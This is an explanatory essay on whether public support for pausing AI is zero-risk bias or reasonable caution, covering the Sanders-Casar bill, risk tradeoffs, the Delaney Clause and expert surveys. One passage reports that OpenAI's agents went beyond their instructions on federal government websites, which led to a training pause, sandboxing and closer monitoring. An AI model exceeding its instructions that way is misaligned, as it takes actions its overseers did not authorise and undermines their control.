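# Zero-risk intuitions and risk-risk tradeoffs in public opinion on pausing AI

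## What a pause on AI means and how risks are weighed

A pause on artificial intelligence (AI) means halting the development of AI systems more powerful than today's, either for a set time or until some condition is met. About two thirds of Americans tell pollsters they favour one. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), for example, reports support for a bill that would pause the most advanced work and permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. People disagree about whether such answers reflect a mistake about risk, a sound judgement, or not much of a judgement.

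The word "pause" refers to several different proposals, and a person can favour one and oppose another.

### Slowdowns, pauses and bans

In a slowdown, work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) continues at a lower pace. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, have both called for one, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI has also said it will press for international standards on when development should "slow or stop". A slowdown can consist simply of devoting more resources to checks. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, and said that tighter security had delayed its frontier research.

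Many Americans may want only a slowdown in AI development. The poll question behind Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) was about speed, and a person can think AI is developing too fast without wanting it to stop.

A temporary pause has a stated length. The best-known request for one came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter about systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In it, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists called on AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months", and on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs would not, as Sen. Bernie Sanders's office recalled in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The leading labs kept training, and no government imposed a moratorium.

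A conditional pause lasts until a condition is met, so nobody knows its length at the start, and much depends on who decides whether the condition has been met. The bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 is one example. It would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, though it would not directly halt the development of models.

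A pause can also have conditions for when it begins. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quoted Meta and OpenAI as saying in 2025 that they would stop development if their technology became too advanced for them to operate safely. It also quoted Anthropic making a similar commitment in 2023.

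A ban has no end date. Lawmakers can repeal it, but nothing in it expires.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

The most prominent proposal in Congress combines a conditional pause with a ban. Senator Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would pause systems trained with 10^25 or more computer operations. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

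The ban would be permanent. It would apply to any system that outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

How much existing AI the ban would cover is disputed. The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, treats any system as superintelligence if it can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which is a lower bar than the word suggests. The bill would also outlaw any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, among them the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's opinion article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites the sponsors' own statement that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and concludes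 that the bill would make current frontier systems illegal. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Both claims can be true, since most AI is far from the frontier. But asking the public about halting more powerful systems is different from asking about banning systems already in use.

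In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus (2026) wrote that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for a number of years, and that the country certainly needs an AI agency, but he opposed the bill because its ban was permanent and unilateral. A voter who shares his view has no obvious answer to a poll question about the bill as a whole. People also heard different accounts of the bill. Marcus reproduced a post on X, with about 309,000 views, saying that all AI development in the United States would stop. In his own post that day, Sanders called for an immediate global pause on advanced AI and did not mention the ban.

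The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it faced long odds from the start in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Donald Trump has said that the United States is not going to be "putting on brakes". In early December, Sanders was still urging the Senate to pass a pause and a ban. Unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. Casar has described a narrower "skinny bill" as a priority for the new Congress. Reason reported that it would target recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI.

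### OpenAI's own pauses

Companies can also pause without a law. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company cited a security incident involving the AI startup Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. Staff used the two weeks to strengthen the research environments and extend monitoring. The largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published its account.

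A second pause followed in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. In a statement reported by Condon, the company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops. The pause was conditional, and OpenAI itself would judge when to restart. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards that include keeping models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research and closely monitoring their behaviour when the company uses them internally.

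OpenAI also delayed the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Delaying a release keeps a model from customers but does not necessarily stop anyone from developing the next one.

When Sanders's office announced the bill on 3 September, it complained that the companies had taken no "meaningful steps" to honour their promises to halt. OpenAI's August pause is only limited evidence against that charge, because it lasted two weeks, covered one kind of training, and did not bind any of OpenAI's competitors. The 2023 signatories had wanted every lab to stop for at least six months.

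### Weighing one risk against another

In the December speech, Sanders granted that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Whether a pause is the safe choice depends on what else it would change. Cappelletti noted that one of the main arguments against sweeping restrictions is that the United States might slow down while China carried on. Casar himself spoke of AI's potential to bring "medical breakthroughs", which a long pause could postpone. A choice in which reducing one risk raises or prolongs another is a risk-risk tradeoff, and the risk that grows or lasts longer is the countervailing risk.

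Comparing risks requires a common measure, usually expected value. This is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Suppose that residents of a town of 100,000 people each have, on average, an 8 in 100,000 chance of dying on a dangerous road this year and a 4 in 100,000 chance of dying from polluted water. Multiplying each probability by 100,000 residents gives 8 expected deaths from the road and 4 from the water, or 12 in all.

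The town can spend its whole budget on making the water completely safe, or split the money and halve both hazards.

| What the town does | Road deaths | Water deaths | Total | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Removes the water hazard | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Halves both hazards | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Halving both risks saves two more lives a year than cleaning up the water. Someone who still prefers to clean up the water because that brings one of the risks down to zero shows zero-risk bias, a preference for eliminating one risk entirely over a larger reduction in total risk. The term applies when someone cares only about how many people die. People can also have other reasons for this choice. A town that has removed a hazard for good may be able to stop paying for inspections, and residents may think that poisoned water wrongs them in a way that a bad road does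 not.

A countervailing risk can undo the gain. If the town made its water safe by closing the local wells, and the longer drives to fetch water caused 5 more road deaths a year, water deaths would fall to 0 but road deaths would rise to 13, for a total of one more death than if the town had done nothing.

Probability neglect, another habit of thought that matters for AI, means reacting to how bad or frightening an outcome is while giving little weight to how likely it is. For example, a person neglecting probability might pay as much to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of a disaster as to avoid a 1-in-100 chance of the same disaster.

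A dread risk is one that people see as catastrophic, uncontrollable, involuntary and fatal. People want to reduce such risks more than the expected deaths alone would suggest. If the town had a chemical plant instead of the road, with a 1-in-100 chance each year of an explosion that killed 800 people, the expected deaths would still be 8 a year (0.01 × 800). But residents would probably press harder for action.

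Those residents are not necessarily wrong. Counting expected deaths means treating 800 deaths in one night as no worse than 800 deaths spread over a century, and a reasonable person can reject that, especially if humanity could not recover from the disaster. Expected deaths are also much harder to estimate for AI than for roads, because the town can count its road deaths but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. One Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, while Trump believes that fears about AI are overblown.

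### Three readings of the polls

The zero-risk reading is that most support for a pause comes from the habits just described, namely wanting a frightening danger gone and giving little thought to its probability or to the downsides of a pause. The reasonable-caution reading is that the public is responding sensibly, even without an exact probability, to a risk that is severe, possibly irreversible and poorly understood. The untested-answer reading is that most respondents replied quickly to a question they had hardly considered, so the polls are weak evidence of either bias or good sense.

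These readings differ on whether fear makes people disregard probability, whether people value eliminating a risk for its own sake, and whether the public sees AI as a dread risk. They also differ on whether a pause would prevent more harm than it caused, and whether support lasts once people hear the costs or have had time to deliberate. A fall in support would be hard to interpret on its own, because people who had been ignoring the costs and people who had never thought about the question might both change their answers.

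## The case that support for a pause is a zero-risk reaction

The zero-risk reading rests on the argument that fear makes people disregard probabilities and the downsides of precautions. Scholars of risk developed this argument to explain public reactions to nuclear power, toxic waste and terrorism, and other writers have since applied parts of it to AI.

### From a frightening image to a law

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the fullest account in *Probability Neglect* (2002), written about a year after the September 11 attacks. He argued that "when intense emotions are engaged, people tend to focus on the adverse outcome" and pay little attention to its probability.

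People who can easily picture the worst case, such as a plane crash, feel fear and act on it rather than on the odds, even if they know them. Sunstein describes people who refuse to fly after a crash while admitting that the risk is tiny. In one experiment he relied on, people offered to pay only slightly more to avoid a near-certain electric shock than to avoid an unlikely one. His own experiment, on arsenic in drinking water, pointed to the same effect but was inconclusive.

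Neglecting a probability differs from overestimating it. Someone who has just watched a film about a rogue machine may think such a disaster is likely, and good information could correct that belief. But a better estimate won't change the reaction of someone who is neglecting probability, because they aren't using an estimate. Sunstein conceded that the two are usually hard to tell apart in practice, so it is hard to know from poll answers alone which one a respondent is doing.

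Frightened people then ask the government to act, and elected officials tend to oblige. Interest groups add to the pressure by publicising the worst case. At Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside an abandoned hazardous waste site, the local health department published controlled studies that found little evidence of harm, but residents stayed alarmed. Congress later passed a clean-up law, in Sunstein's view without carefully considering its likely benefits.

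Such rules can cost a lot for each life they save. When the Environmental Protection Agency banned asbestos pipe, it expected the ban to save three lives over thirteen years at a cost of $128 million to $277 million. A federal appeals court struck the regulation down in 1991, and Sunstein read the ruling as a sign that judges already had some sense of the problem.

Telling people that the odds are low may not help. Sunstein cites studies in which concern about an unlikely danger rose after people discussed it, even when most of what they heard was reassuring. He therefore favoured safeguards against turning public fear directly into law, such as a requirement that agencies weigh costs against benefits and a White House office that reviews their regulations. (He later ran that office under President Obama.) If he is right, two thirds of Americans favouring a pause is a reason to examine the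 idea but not, on its own, to enact it.

He also made an exception, important for AI, for disasters to which nobody can assign a probability. In those cases, he thought it reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. He wrote that the anthrax letters of 2001 may have been such a case, though he still considered the public's fear disproportionate.

### The risks of avoiding risk

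Fear can also lead people to act when doing nothing would be safer. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, called this "action bias" and thought it especially likely when officials can earn credit for responding. Their main environmental example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission expected the radiation to cause less than one case of cancer. By Zeckhauser and Sunstein's account, the accident turned opinion so strongly against nuclear power that the United States built no new nuclear plants for 30 years. They wrote, without giving an estimate, that the coal and oil plants built instead "surely caused many more health problems" through air pollution.

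The sniper attacks around Washington, D.C., in 2002 are a smaller example. Some residents drove to Virginia for petrol, and the extra driving almost certainly raised their risk of dying. Zeckhauser and Sunstein still saw value in measures that only make people feel safer. For example, a police horse may deter fewer criminals than a patrol car, but the sound of its hooves at night calms people.

Three Mile Island also prompted the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, to defend his thesis that "no risk is the highest risk of all". Writing days after the accident, he argued that people make a technology safer by using it, finding its faults and fixing them, so a society that demands proof of safety in advance prevents the learning that would have made the technology safe.

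Prevention also uses up resources that would otherwise be available when something unforeseen goes wrong. Small firms cannot afford to guard against every conceivable danger, so strict rules leave everybody depending on a few large organisations, which may all make the same mistake. Wildavsky called preventing harms "anticipation" and recovering from them "resilience".

A year later, Wildavsky (1980) added in *Richer is Safer* that safety from accidents and disease had risen along with wealth between 1870 and 1970, so a costly precaution could make people less safe by making them poorer. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous* quotes the liability expert Peter Huber as saying that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

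Resilience has a limit with AI, because people can learn from a reactor accident that nearly everyone survives, but not from human extinction. Wildavsky wanted a balance between anticipation and resilience, and he would have guarded in advance against the most likely or most dangerous threats. A supporter of a pause could agree and argue that advanced AI is one of those threats.

### The Delaney Clause

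The Delaney Clause in American food law is an unusually pure example of a zero-risk rule. It has applied to food additives since 1958 and to colour additives since 1960. Once regulators find that an additive induces "cancer in man or animal", they may not approve it at any dose, however small the danger to people and whatever the benefit. For other hazards, a manufacturer has to show only a "reasonable certainty of no harm", which has never meant zero risk, according to Regulation's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985).

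Congress had reasons for this. In 1960 the health secretary, Arthur Flemming, testified that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen, and asked why the country should take the risk. Several legislators also thought that artificial colours were worth very little, so the country would lose almost nothing by banning some of them.

By the 1980s scientists were estimating very small risks, and the rule began to look strange. Two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, had caused cancer in laboratory animals, but a panel of government scientists put the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red. By comparison, eating one peanut with the permitted level of a natural toxin every 250 days carries a risk of about 1 in 1 million. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called the dyes' risks "so trivial as to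 be effectively no risk" and approved both. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the risks were trivial but ruled, "with some reluctance", that the clause left no room for an exception.

The judges also explained how the rule could make people less safe. Congress had set a zero-risk standard only for cancer, so a manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a 1-in-20-million lifetime risk might switch to a dye that was toxic in some other way and carried a 1-in-10-million risk. If 200 million people used the product, the expected number harmed would rise from 10 to 20. As far as the court could tell, nobody had pointed this out to Congress.

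Pesticides raised the same problem on a larger scale. In *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), a National Research Council committee warned that banning carcinogenic fungicides one at a time could in some cases raise the cancer risk from food, because farmers might switch to something as dangerous or worse. The committee also estimated the effects of different rules for 28 suspect pesticides. A zero-risk rule triggered by residues in processed food would remove 55% of the estimated cancer risk. A rule that tolerated risks below 1 in 1 million but covered all food would remove 98%, because of its wider coverage, and end only 32% of the permitted uses. A zero-risk rule for all food would remove the entire estimated risk, but only by ending every permitted use.

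In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause but kept it for additives. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) revoked its approval of the food dye Red No. 3 because high doses had caused cancer in male rats by a mechanism that does not occur in humans. Food makers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using it, and drug makers have another year, according to Covington's *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization* (2025).

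The clause has had defenders too. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, recorded the view that zero was a "cautious and prudent societal judgment" because nobody could quantify the risk from carcinogens. That defence was stronger in 1960 than in 1987, when the judges had risk estimates for both dyes. AI is arguably closer to the 1960 case, since nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of catastrophe. But legislators in 1960 could believe they were giving up only some bright colours, and few people would consider advanced AI so small a loss.

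### The argument applied to AI

Applied to a pause, the argument has four empirical premises, which evidence could in principle support or refute, and one value judgement.

1. The chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe is small. (Empirical)
2. Most people who support a pause ignore how small it is. (Empirical)
3. A pause would have large costs, including lost benefits and new dangers. (Empirical)
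4. Most people who support a pause overlook those costs. (Empirical)
5. Governments should weigh probable harms against probable benefits and should not act on fear of the worst case alone. (Value judgement)

The conclusion is that most public support for a pause is a mistake, and that lawmakers should give it little weight.

The full argument is hard to find in print. Critics of a pause usually defend one or two of the premises, and some would reject one of the others.

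Ronald Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, argued for the first premise from history. He wrote that people are "terrible at foresight" and recalled that in 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century. Failed predictions of extinction are weak evidence, though, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, challenged the steps by which AI would supposedly destroy humanity, from an intelligence explosion to lethal aims. His evidence stops in 2025, before the incidents that led OpenAI to pause some of its own training. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema, calls extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario" and warns that such an emotive subject may backfire. It argues that policymakers should concentrate on the harms AI is already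 doing, so it does not support leaving the technology alone.

Fewer writers have defended the second premise. In an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker included AI in a growing list of doomsday fears. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow* summarises his argument that fear of hypothetical disasters has itself endangered people, for example in the nuclear arms race and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Pinker was describing what fear can do, but he wrote years before the current polls and was not writing about a pause. According to New Humanist's *He Who Fights Monsters and AI*, the investor Peter Thiel, who has money in AI companies, has warned that fear-driven overregulation of AI could do more harm than good.

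*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, perhaps comes closest to making the whole argument. It argues that the debate over regulating AI leaves out trade-offs, but it attributes public wariness of new technology to status quo bias (overvaluing what one already has) and a dislike of uncertainty, not to probability neglect.

Critics have had more to say about costs. *Stop the AI Pause*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that advocates of a unilateral halt "fail to account for" the advantages the United States might lose. That criticism may not apply to a poll respondent who wants every country to stop. Thierer (2023), in *On Pausing AI*, endorsed the argument of AI scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun against a six-month pause, that governments should address risks from particular applications and let the underlying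 technology develop. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, called a pause the wrong solution. A person can hold these objections to the policy without any theory of why the public disagrees.

According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, Sunstein suggested that people who hate losses more than they enjoy gains will notice what a new technology threatens and play down the benefits they give up by restricting it.

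People can oppose early regulation and still take AI seriously. The policy analyst Dean Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, but he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that premature rules could cause the outcomes lawmakers want to avoid.

Sunstein's writing on AI is more guarded than his 2002 essay. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* (2024), he treated AI as a possible case of unknown probabilities, in which strong precautions might be justified, but objected that eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. His objection supports the third premise, but treating the probability of catastrophe as unknown means giving up the first, which requires that probability to be small.

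The first premise needs care because a small probability can carry a large expected loss. A 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. The second and fourth premises concern how people reach their opinion, and someone who never thinks about probability can still favour a good policy by luck. A pause could therefore still be the right policy even if the public is biased.

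The "zero-risk" label also fits some proposals better than others. A six-month pause leaves most of the danger in place when it ends, so someone who supports only that is hardly demanding zero risk. The permanent ban on superintelligence in the Sanders-Casar bill is much closer to the zero-risk standard of the Delaney Clause.

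## The case that public caution about AI is reasonable

The zero-risk argument holds only if the chance of an AI catastrophe is small. Many people who study the question professionally do not think it is, and most defences of public caution start from that disagreement. Other defences would apply even if the chance were modest. They are based on what a count of expected deaths leaves out, the value of waiting when a mistake is permanent, or habits of thought that make people worry too little.

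### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have good records of predicting world events. An earlier round, *Wave 2* (2025), surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people in industry and think-tank researchers.

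In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

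| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With about 8 billion people alive, such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million. A 2% chance of that means at least 16 million expected deaths, and a 10% chance means at least 80 million. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. That supports slowing down, though the panel compared two possible worlds and did not estimate what a pause would do.

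The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the median member of the public at 35%.

At least on this one question, ordinary people expect less harm from AI than experts do, which is the reverse of the pattern that first made scholars distrust public fear. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) opens with a project from the late 1980s in which the Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's health worries with those of its own experts. The public's top concerns included radioactive waste and nuclear accidents, which the experts did not rank. But the people who favour a pause on AI may not be typical of the public, and someone can underrate the risk of accidents while overrating the risk of extinction.

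Another group of experts gave higher figures for a broader kind of disaster. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries, who estimated how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do by 2030. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Harm counted as "catastrophic" if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

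The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carried on as they were. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's skill at deception or weapons design (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%), and 18.0% for the concentration of power (12.1% to 24.8%).

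A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, so some of the outcomes that count as catastrophic here are far less severe than human extinction. Readers also cannot add the 24 probabilities together to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about that overall chance.

The sample probably also over-represents worried people. The researchers invited 826 people through channels they could track, and 163 of them completed the survey, while others volunteered. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. The researchers acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than trained forecasters do.

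The study also included estimates for a scenario in which governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. In that scenario, the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12%, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. Supporters of a pause can point to the danger that remains, while opponents can point out that, by these estimates, ordinary safeguards would cut the two largest risks almost in half without a pause.

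### Whether the estimates mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore numbers of this kind, at least for human extinction. They make their argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of a large asteroid strike from the frequency of small ones and the physics of impacts. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so estimates of it rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

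Estimates of the risk also vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%.

A good track record does not settle which forecaster to believe about very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, though one never reports a probability below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But such events are rare, and under a common scoring rule it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better.

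Their conclusion is partly political. They argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's hunch is not one. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones, such as calling a risk "negligible". Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, cited its record on Ukraine. The site's users put the chance of a Russian invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that forecasters can follow a developing crisis, but wars have many precedents,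 so it does little to show that anyone can tell a 1% chance of extinction from a 0.01% chance.

Aryeh Englander made a simpler reply in a comment under the essay on the site then called AI Snake Oil. He asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to make the danger worse. He added that the opposite policy was not obviously right either.

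Their objection weakens the estimates for 2100 the most. It weakens the forecast about 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage much less, because forecasters can learn from many past cyberattacks and infrastructure failures, and people will be able to check the forecast against what happens. Anyone who accepts the objection in full also has to give up the claim that the chance of catastrophe is small. A voter who says "nobody knows, and that worries me" would then be right about the state of knowledge.

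### What death tolls leave out

The psychologist Paul Slovic spent decades asking people to rate hazards. He found that they cared about the number of deaths, but also about whether those at risk had agreed to the hazard, whether anyone could control it, whether it fell on some people more than others, whether it threatened future generations, and how much dread it inspired. Slovic thought these concerns were legitimate and the public's idea of risk was "much richer" than the experts'. He called the two outlooks "rival rationalities" and wanted each side to respect the other.

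Advanced AI does badly on several of these counts. A handful of companies decide how fast to build it, and people who never use it would also suffer in any catastrophe. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed judged AI users and members of the public to be the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for addressing those risks. They rated the companies that supply computing power and data among the least vulnerable. One participant said that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". A person could therefore want a pause as a matter of fairness, without believing that a catastrophe was likely.

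Sunstein accepted that such factors matter but thought Slovic had overstated their importance. "Voluntary" and "involuntary", for instance, are not clear categories, since nobody has to fly and many smokers cannot stop. He suggested asking whether people know about a risk and how hard it would be for them to avoid it. AI still looks involuntary by that test, because people can easily decline to use a chatbot but cannot opt out of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

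He also offered a less flattering explanation of the public's fears, borrowed from the political scientist Howard Margolis. People often see the dangers of a thing but not its benefits. New York parents demanded that the city remove asbestos from its schools, although experts thought the risk was very small. The parents changed their minds when the work closed the schools for weeks. On this account, they had not been weighing consent or fairness.

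The legal scholar Dan Kahan, with Slovic and two others, made a different challenge in *Fear of Democracy* (2005), a review of Sunstein's 2005 book on the same theme. They argued that Sunstein had overlooked "cultural cognition", the tendency to see as dangerous whatever conflicts with one's picture of a good society. In *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Kahan summarised the dispute as one between three models of how people judge risk. "Rational weighers" add up costs and benefits correctly. "Irrational weighers", as Sunstein's book portrays people, try to do this but fail. "Cultural evaluators" take whatever position on a risk best expresses their values.

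Kahan argues, for example, that egalitarians want stricter gun laws more because they dislike what guns stand for than because they are sure of the effect on safety. If many arguments about risk are like that, handing them to experts in cost-benefit analysis corrects the public's errors but also takes away the public's decision about values, on which experts have "no special competence".

Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that cultural cognition is a form of faulty reasoning, because people pick up beliefs from those around them and let their moral commitments decide what they think the facts are. He wrote that a democracy should respond to its citizens' values but not to their blunders. Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that worldviews shape experts' judgements too, and that a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing the public's perceptions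 as errors.

Sunstein's distinction between values and facts is useful for AI, even for people who reject his conclusions. "A few companies should not be allowed to decide this for everyone" is a statement of values. No forecast could refute it, and it deserves weight in a democracy whatever the odds of catastrophe. "AI will probably kill us all by 2030" is a factual claim, so it needs evidence, however sincerely people believe it.

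Kahan's model also complicates the case for having the law follow public opinion on AI. He worried that laws about risk can impose one group's vision of society on everyone else, and conceded that the dry language of cost-benefit analysis might help reduce conflict between groups.

### The value of waiting

Sunstein, himself a critic of public fear, proposed what he called the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) and *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007).

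Under the mildest version of the principle, governments should take the expected value of even unlikely catastrophes seriously, because voters and politicians often ignore them. A stronger version adds that very large disasters do disproportionate harm, since they also destroy the institutions that survivors would need. Under the most demanding version, when nobody can assign probabilities, regulators should apply the maximin rule and reject an option whose worst case is much worse than the others', unless doing so would be extraordinarily burdensome.

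Few people would deny that the worst outcome of building superintelligence is much worse than the worst outcome of waiting a few years for it. The dispute is over how much of a burden waiting would be. In his more recent writing on AI, Sunstein stresses the extraordinary gains that strong precautions could forfeit, so he does not treat the precautionary principle as an automatic case for a pause.

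He proposed a companion principle for irreversible harms, drawing on the economics of options. An investor may pay for the right to buy a share later, once its prospects are clearer. Similarly, a society may give something up now to keep a choice open until it knows more. The value of keeping the choice open is called option value.

Suppose a new technology can run for two periods. If it is safe, it brings benefits worth 10 in each period. If it is dangerous, using it at any time causes a permanent loss of 100. Today people think there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, and by the second period research will have shown whether it is.

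| Choice | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use it now | 20 | −100 | 8 |
| Wait, then use it only if safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Using the technology now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, which is better than never using it. Waiting is better still, with an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Compared with using the technology now, waiting gives up 9 in expected benefits but avoids an expected loss of 10. So someone who believes that the technology is probably safe, and that its benefits outweigh its dangers on average, can sensibly vote to wait.

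Whether waiting is better depends on the chance of danger and the size of the loss. If the loss is 100, waiting is better only when the chance of danger is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. At 5%, using the technology now is worth 14 and waiting is worth 9.5. If the loss is 1,000, waiting is slightly better even at a 1% chance of danger, worth 9.9 compared with 9.8 for using the technology now.

The value of waiting depends even more on what people learn in the meantime. In the original example, suppose the research detects a dangerous technology only nine times out of ten. The remaining 1% chance of disaster lowers the expected value of waiting by 1, to 8, the same as going ahead. If the research reveals nothing, society faces the original gamble with only one period left to collect the gains. That gamble is worth −1, so society would do better to reject it, and waiting would have reduced the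 technology's value from 8 to zero.

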